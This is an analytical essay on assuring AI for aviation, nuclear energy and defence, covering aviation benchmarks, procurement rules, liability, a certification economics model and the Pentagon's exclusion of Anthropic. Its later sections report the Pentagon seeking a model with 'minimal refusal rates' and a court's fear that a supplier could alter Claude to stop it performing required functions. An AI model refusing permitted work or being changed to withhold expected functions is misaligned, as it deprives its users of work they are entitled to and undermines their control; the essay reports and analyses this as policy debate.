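The first set of proposed European rules for AI in aviation leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace. The draft guidance of June 2026 does cover language models, but mefby reports that it would accept off-the-shelf models only after careful evaluation and with strict limits on criticality. In September, EASA still listed language models among emerging technologies for discussion. Companies are exploring uses on the ground. The Lufthansa Group, for example, told EASA's 2025 AI conference that it was investigating a troubleshooting assistant based on a language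 model.

*Pre-Flight* (2026) tests such models' knowledge of aviation with 300 multiple-choice questions on regulations, ground operations and complex scenarios. The best model in the July results answered 82.7% correctly, up from roughly 75% for the best in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored around 95%, but in an informal quiz with few participants. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score would not show how often a model invents procedures when answering open-ended questions. *Pre-Flight* recommends such tests as a precondition only for uses that are not safety-critical.

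Known uses in nuclear energy are document search and drafting, where a worker can check the result. ONR finds single-task models easier to validate than general-purpose generative AI, and it limited its recent sandbox to single-task models. It is also trying out language models in its own regulatory work.

The Pentagon has moved much faster. GenAI.mil, its portal for generative AI, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It added Grok and ChatGPT in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both new tools hold Impact Level 5 accreditation (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*), which allows them to handle controlled unclassified information. The accreditation concerns data security and is not evidence that the tools' answers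 are right.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also calls for suppliers to make their latest models available to the department within 30 days of public release, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the memo's statement that this will be "a primary procurement criterion". To detect a rise in errors from 1% to 2% within 30 days, testers would have to label about 27 cases a day for each task. That is feasible for a few important tasks, but not for everything that 1.7 million people might ask. The rule is defensible for drafting emails, but for intelligence analysis or targeting, the department should keep the old version until the new one has passed its tests.

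Test results for the public version of a model may not apply to the military version. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model tuned to refuse less is a different configuration, and testers need to find out what else the tuning changed.

A buyer may also have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. According to garymarklevin's blog post *AI and the DOD*, Anthropic objected to a contract clause that might have allowed its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was close to moving all its classified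 AI work to other models. Standard interfaces make such a switch easier, but the buyer still needs new test results for every task that relied on the old model's results.

### When the supplier withholds evidence

The organisation that seeks approval has to provide the evidence, even if it bought the model from someone else. In American aviation, the FAA holds companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance, however they produced the evidence. In British nuclear plants, ONR allows a dutyholder to delegate some governance work to suppliers, but the dutyholder remains legally accountable. ONR says that dutyholders need expertise to judge a supplier's AI, and that this expertise is currently limited in the nuclear sector. A defence ministry can demand evidence through its contract, and if it fields the system without that evidence, it accepts the risk itself.

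A supplier's trade secrets do not excuse a gap in the safety case. But the buyer may not need the model's weights if it can test the exact version on its own unpublished test cases. EASA suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. An outside laboratory could inspect the training data under a confidentiality agreement and report only its findings. If the supplier refuses that too, the buyer can use the model only where its failure would do little harm, or choose another product.

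The contract should name the version and require notice before any change. It should also let the buyer keep the old version long enough to test the new one, and give the authority access to records after an incident. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models, but this does not include the weights or the full training data.

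The rules on liability for harm differ by sector. Under the international nuclear liability conventions, the operator alone normally has to compensate victims of a nuclear accident, even if a supplier's software caused it. The operator can usually recover the money only if the contract says so. For other products, a revised EU directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a supplier fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise. In the United States, a defence contractor can often escape liability for a design that the government approved, but not if the contractor knew of a danger and failed to warn the government.

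## Judge whether trustworthiness decides who can sell

A buyer whose supplier withholds evidence can refuse to buy or decide that it doesn't need the evidence. Many people in the industry argue that buyers don't have this choice, because no AI system can enter these markets unless its maker can show that it is trustworthy. If they are right, a supplier should pay for assurance before almost anything else, but if they are only partly right, it should find out which customers insist on it.

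### Who makes the claim

The French defence and aerospace company Thales puts the claim most firmly. Its *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* calls trust in AI "a prerequisite for its large-scale deployment", especially in critical systems. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI also called trustworthiness a prerequisite for uptake. Terrier makes the narrower claim that nobody can certify any level of safety without regulation and standards, which is nearly true by definition.

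Several of these advocates would gain if buyers believed them. Thales sells AI products for aviation and defence and, with Airbus, co-chairs the EUROCAE group writing the aviation standard. Terrier directs the programmes of CEA-List, a public research institute. Its *Implementing an open, sovereign platform* describes tools that will help companies certify AI, and its *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* presents the institute's own software for testing how robust a model is.

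Both organisations belonged to Confiance.ai, a publicly funded French research programme on AI for critical systems that ran from 2021 to September 2024, according to ActuIA. Airbus, Safran and Naval Group were also founding members, and CEA-List says the programme aimed for technological leadership and competitiveness for French companies.

None of this makes the claim false, and people who have spent years trying to certify AI know the obstacles well. But their interest is a good reason to check the claim against what authorities and buyers do. The claim also has at least four versions, which need different evidence:

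- The law bars systems without assurance.
- Buyers refuse them.
- Insurers and courts make them too expensive.
- Users will not rely on them.

In the first three versions, market access depends on whether the supplier can demonstrate trustworthiness, which keeps out safe systems that lack evidence and lets in dangerous ones with convincing evidence. The fourth version depends on trust, which may have little to do with evidence.

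### Why a market might need certificates

The economic argument comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, which uses second-hand cars as its example. The argument applies to any product whose quality the seller knows and the buyer cannot see.

Suppose half of the weld readers on sale are good and half are bad, and a nuclear plant cannot tell them apart. A good reader costs £100,000 to make and is worth £150,000 to the plant. A bad one costs £20,000 to make and is worth £30,000.

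1. The plant will pay no more than the average value, which is £90,000.
2. Makers of good readers would lose £10,000 on each sale, so they leave the market.
3. Plants realise that only bad readers are left, and the price falls to £30,000 or less.

Plants would have paid for good readers, but nobody sells them any more. In this example, the makers of good readers stay in the market only if at least 58% of the readers on sale are good.

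A credible certificate can restore the market. If it costs £20,000, the maker of a good reader can sell it for up to £150,000, for a profit of up to £30,000. The maker of a bad reader can apply too, and would earn up to £120,000 more by passing. If bad readers have a 10% chance of passing, the expected gain is at most £12,000, which is less than the fee, so their makers won't apply. If the chance is 30%, the expected gain is up to £36,000, so they will apply, and certified readers will again be a mixture of good and bad. With these figures, the certificate works only if fewer than one in six bad readers would pass.

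The argument therefore depends on the certifier being competent, and honest enough not to let applicants retake the test until they pass. A reader that finds only 90% of cracks has a 21% chance of passing the 29-crack test at least once in five attempts. The certificate also has to apply to the version the plant receives, which is harder to guarantee when the maker keeps retraining the model.

The model fits learned software imperfectly, because Akerlof's car sellers know which cars are bad, while the maker of a neural network may not know how good the network is. In that case, makers of good networks have no reason to leave the market, since they cannot tell that their networks are good, but they also earn nothing extra by improving them. Certification would still help, because the seller and the buyer would both learn from the test how good the network is.

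Akerlof also described other remedies, such as guarantees and brand names, and a nuclear plant can run its own blind test. Certificates are compulsory in aviation mainly because passengers and people on the ground, whom the model leaves out, are not parties to the sale. A well-informed airline might accept a risk on their behalf that they would refuse.

### Where the law decides

The legal version of the claim is strongest in civil aviation, because an airline may not fly with unapproved equipment even if it wants to. For example, manufacturers proposed flying airliners with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025, a study for EASA concluded that nobody could yet sufficiently show this to be as safe as having two pilots on duty, so the proposal has no route to approval for now.

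Two American reactor companies provide the best-documented nuclear cases, although neither was selling AI. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety equipment. Oklo could not build its reactor or sell electricity from it, but it could still raise money on the prospect of approval. It listed its shares in 2024, and in October 2025 investors valued it at more than $20 billion.

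NuScale reported spending more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023. Ten months later, NuScale and its first customer cancelled their project because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far. Approval let NuScale into the market, but the company still had to offer a price that customers would pay.

Trustworthiness is a condition of market access only for uses on which safety depends. A great deal of AI enters these industries without approval. Airlines and nuclear plants, for example, can buy tools for drafting and document search without any authority examining the model. A supplier can therefore sell the weld reader first as a training aid for inspectors and collect evidence before proposing that anyone rely on it.

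In defence, the legal bar is weaker because senior officials can waive many of the requirements.

### Whether buyers refuse

When the law already bars a system, it is hard to tell what buyers would have done on their own. An aircraft maker demands certification evidence from the supplier of the runway camera because it could not deliver the aircraft without that evidence.

Armies have more freedom to weigh reliability against other merits. They will accept a high error rate in return for a low price, as with Ukraine's attack drones, or a fast search, as with the Maven system.

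Daedalean, founded in 2016, spent years working towards civil certification of its landing system. In 2025 Destinus, a maker of military drones, agreed to buy the company for about 180 million Swiss francs, before Daedalean had announced an approval for the system. One acquisition doesn't establish a trend, but it fits the view that defence buyers pay sooner for technology that civil aviation authorities are still examining.

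### Whether insurers and courts make unassured systems too expensive

In theory, an insurer could do a regulator's work by setting premiums according to risk. Suppose an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and a crash would cost $1 billion. If a system causes one crash every billion hours, the expected loss is $3,000 a year for each aircraft. If it causes one every ten million hours, the expected loss is $300,000. An insurer who could tell these two systems apart would charge very different premiums, and the worse one would be hard to sell.

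But testing cannot measure rates this low, so aviation insurers rely on the authorities. The standard London aircraft policy, AVN 1C, requires the insured to comply with airworthiness orders and ensure that the aircraft is airworthy at the start of each flight. Insurance therefore reinforces the legal requirements in aviation, and insurers add little judgement of their own about a neural network.

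Outside aviation, insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Since January 2026, standard forms from Verisk, which many American insurers use, have allowed them to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in some management and professional policies. These exclusions raise the cost of every AI product, good or bad, so they do not reward trustworthiness. A few insurers do look at the evidence, including Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and examines a model before offering cover. If more insurers did this, the third version of the claim would be much more plausible.

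Courts can also drive products off the market, and those products are not always unsafe. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It resumed production after Congress barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Fuel prices, taxes and a glut of used aircraft also contributed to the decline in deliveries. All of these aircraft had FAA certificates, but a federal appeals court confirmed in 2016 that FAA approval of a design does not by itself block a product liability claim under state law.

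Liability influences suppliers less in the other two sectors. Nuclear operators normally bear the liability, so the supplier of the weld reader faces little risk from victims' claims. Armed forces generally bear their own losses and do not need an insurer's permission to field a drone.

### Whether users refuse

The most detailed evidence on users is a survey that EASA closed in January 2024. In *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, Berlenga (2025) reports how 231 aviation professionals rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for eight hypothetical uses of AI. The overall average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. EASA described this as cautious optimism in a news item, while Berlenga concludes that there is a long way to go before professionals consider such systems ethically responsible. The average is only slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, so it doesn't strongly support either description.

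The best-known result is that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, but the survey's own count is 171 of 231, or 74%. Both figures suggest more hostility than there was, because each respondent could reject any of eight uses. If respondents had judged each use independently, a rejection rate of only 16% per use would have produced the 74%.

People gave the lowest ratings to a system that would take over air traffic controllers' work and leave them out of practice, and the next lowest to one that would monitor pilots' bodies to judge their workload. They were most comfortable with software that assigns airlines to terminals. When Berlenga sorted the reasons for rejection by topic, 30% concerned the AI system itself, 28% its effects on people and 11% the use of their data. Only 6% were classified as threats to aviation safety, though doubts about a system's performance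 were counted as concerns about the AI system itself. Much of the resistance would therefore remain even if engineers proved that the systems worked.

Respondents were much surer that they wanted rules. Support for regulation ranged from 80.5% to 98.3% across the six uses where the survey asked about it, according to a presentation on the website of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency.

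EASA recruited respondents online and through its own AI community, and three-quarters of them worked directly with AI, so they do not represent pilots or mechanics in general. They also judged imagined systems, and such opinions are a weak guide to what people will do with real systems at work.

The experiments on automation bias suggest that over-reliance is the greater danger. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, therefore asks for "calibrated trust", which means relying on a system as much as its real abilities justify. Users are not good at this, so their willingness to use a system is poor evidence that it deserves to be on the market. The fourth version of the claim would be true if they were good at it. Users sometimes abandon a product after seeing it fail, as Ukrainian soldiers did with the Altius drone, but by then the supplier has made the first sale.

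### What approval costs, and who can afford it

The FAA estimates that certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years, and certifying a changed version of an existing type takes three to five. Certifying a single system costs less than certifying a whole aircraft, but few cost figures for AI systems are public because companies treat them as confidential.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act depend heavily on whether they include setting up a quality management system. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected compliance for an average high-risk system worth €170,000 to cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. For a company without a quality management system, a supporting study put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000. An established manufacturer of aircraft equipment already has such a system, so it pays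 close to the Commission's estimate, but a start-up may also have to pay to set one up.

Critics therefore object that assurance protects incumbents. Suppose approval of the runway camera costs €20 million. To recover that cost, a company that equips 10,000 aircraft has to charge an extra €2,000 per aircraft, while one that equips 500 has to charge an extra €40,000. Large companies also help to write the standards. When the FAA and an applicant agree on a new way to show compliance, the agreement normally stays confidential, so a competitor may have to negotiate the same points again.

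This objection is largely right about the costs. But they do not justify asking newcomers for less evidence, because a faulty camera from a small company can kill as many people as one from a large company. Published standards and shared test facilities would help more because they reduce the cost of producing the evidence. A newcomer can also begin with a function whose failure does little harm. Collins Aerospace, though an established company, did this with its altitude adviser.

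Another objection is that delay leads to deaths. The Air Force tested early versions of its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in the 1980s but fielded it only in 2014, and it has since saved more than ten pilots. Much of that delay came from funding problems and pilots' fear of unwanted activations, but an approval process can also lead to deaths by delaying a safety system.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to be defective. Suppose a sound runway camera would prevent two accidents a year across all aircraft that carry it, a defective one would cause five, and another year of tests would reveal the defect. If the chance of a defect is 10%, deploying the camera now prevents 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 accidents on average, so waiting does harm. If the chance is 40%, deploying it now causes 0.8 accidents on average, so the tests are worth the wait. Deploying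 now and waiting are equally good when the chance is about 29%.

The objection is therefore strongest for systems that already have good supporting evidence, and for aircraft that crash often without such systems. Light aircraft have far more accidents per flight hour than airliners, which is a good reason for the less demanding rules they already have. But the calculation cannot help a supplier with no evidence, because nobody can then say whether the chance of a defect is 10% or 40%.

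### When the certificate is wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of a certified product that was not safe. MCAS, the function that pushed its nose down, was conventional software. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but many of the FAA officials concerned did not learn of the change. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf also did much of the certification work. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need.

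In Akerlof's terms, the FAA, as certifier, depended on the seller for what it knew about the product. A buyer who relied on the certificate was no better informed than the FAA. Authorities will probably depend on developers of neural networks similarly, because few have enough specialists to question a developer's account of its data.

The case is consistent with the claim that approval controls access to the market. Boeing could sell the aircraft because it was certified, and airlines could not fly it in the United States for 20 months after authorities grounded it. Boeing estimated its direct costs at around $20 billion. But the case refutes the assumption that access proves trustworthiness. Authorities grounded the aircraft only after two crashes, so a supplier or buyer who wants to avoid a similar failure has to look for weaknesses that the certifier missed.

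A certificate can also reveal little about a product. The French company PIP sold breast implants with a CE mark while filling many of them with industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to examine devices or make unannounced visits, although they had to act if there were signs of a problem. Under the AI Act many providers will assess their own systems, so a CE mark on an AI product may sometimes mean even less. The phrase "trustworthy AI" on a brochure means nothing unless the supplier can say which properties it tested, under what conditions, and who checked the results.

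### Who defines trustworthiness for the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier, although Pentagon officials had vetted and praised its language model, Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

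The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, since it argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A restriction on those grounds resembles an operational design domain, or the limits in an aircraft's approved flight manual, which operators in civil aviation have to respect. But Anthropic also said that dropping the restrictions would contradict its values, and its objection to mass surveillance rested partly on gaps in the law, which testing the model could not settle.

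The Pentagon regarded the restrictions as a veto over military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute defends this view, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious because a commander who plans around a model needs to know that it will do the job, and because the government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters for its use of force.

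The courts have disagreed so far. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. The judge added that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

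In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other, broader law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered necessary. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains each new version. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

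CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the majority for not requiring hostile intent, and warns that ordinary licence terms could now make a contractor a security risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The dissenting judge also read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree.

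Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, a judge who later joined the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box". That objection applies equally to the models that would replace it. The exclusion also spread beyond the military without any new evidence about the model. On 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the NRC refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

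So the dispute shows that a powerful buyer can refuse to consider a supplier trustworthy unless the buyer controls every lawful use of the system, a condition that evidence of accuracy cannot satisfy. It does not support the claim that untrustworthy systems cannot be sold to the military, because no test result led to the exclusion. Because a buyer can set this condition, the drone's supplier should agree on permitted uses before it signs. If its tests show that the drone mislabels vehicles in snow, it should present the restriction on use in snow as a performance limit and include the data. A buyer that overrides the limit then does so knowingly and takes responsibility for the risk.

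### Which version holds in each sector

For uses on which safety depends, the four versions hold to different degrees:

| Version of the claim | Civil aviation | Nuclear energy | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law bars unassured systems | Yes | Yes for relying on them, no for selling them | Partly; officials can waive many requirements |
| Buyers refuse them | Yes, mainly because the law leaves them no choice | Yes, mainly because they must answer to the regulator | Often not; they weigh reliability against speed and price |
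| Insurers and courts make them too expensive | Partly; insurance depends on airworthiness | Weakly for suppliers, because the operator is liable | Hardly |
| Users will not rely on them | Weak evidence; over-reliance is the larger danger | Little direct evidence | Sometimes, after the systems have failed in use |

The claim that trustworthiness decides who can sell is therefore almost literally true for the runway camera. For the weld reader, it is true once the plant wants to rely on the result. The drone's supplier can win a contract with much less evidence if the need is urgent, and can lose one for reasons unrelated to how well the drone recognises a tank.
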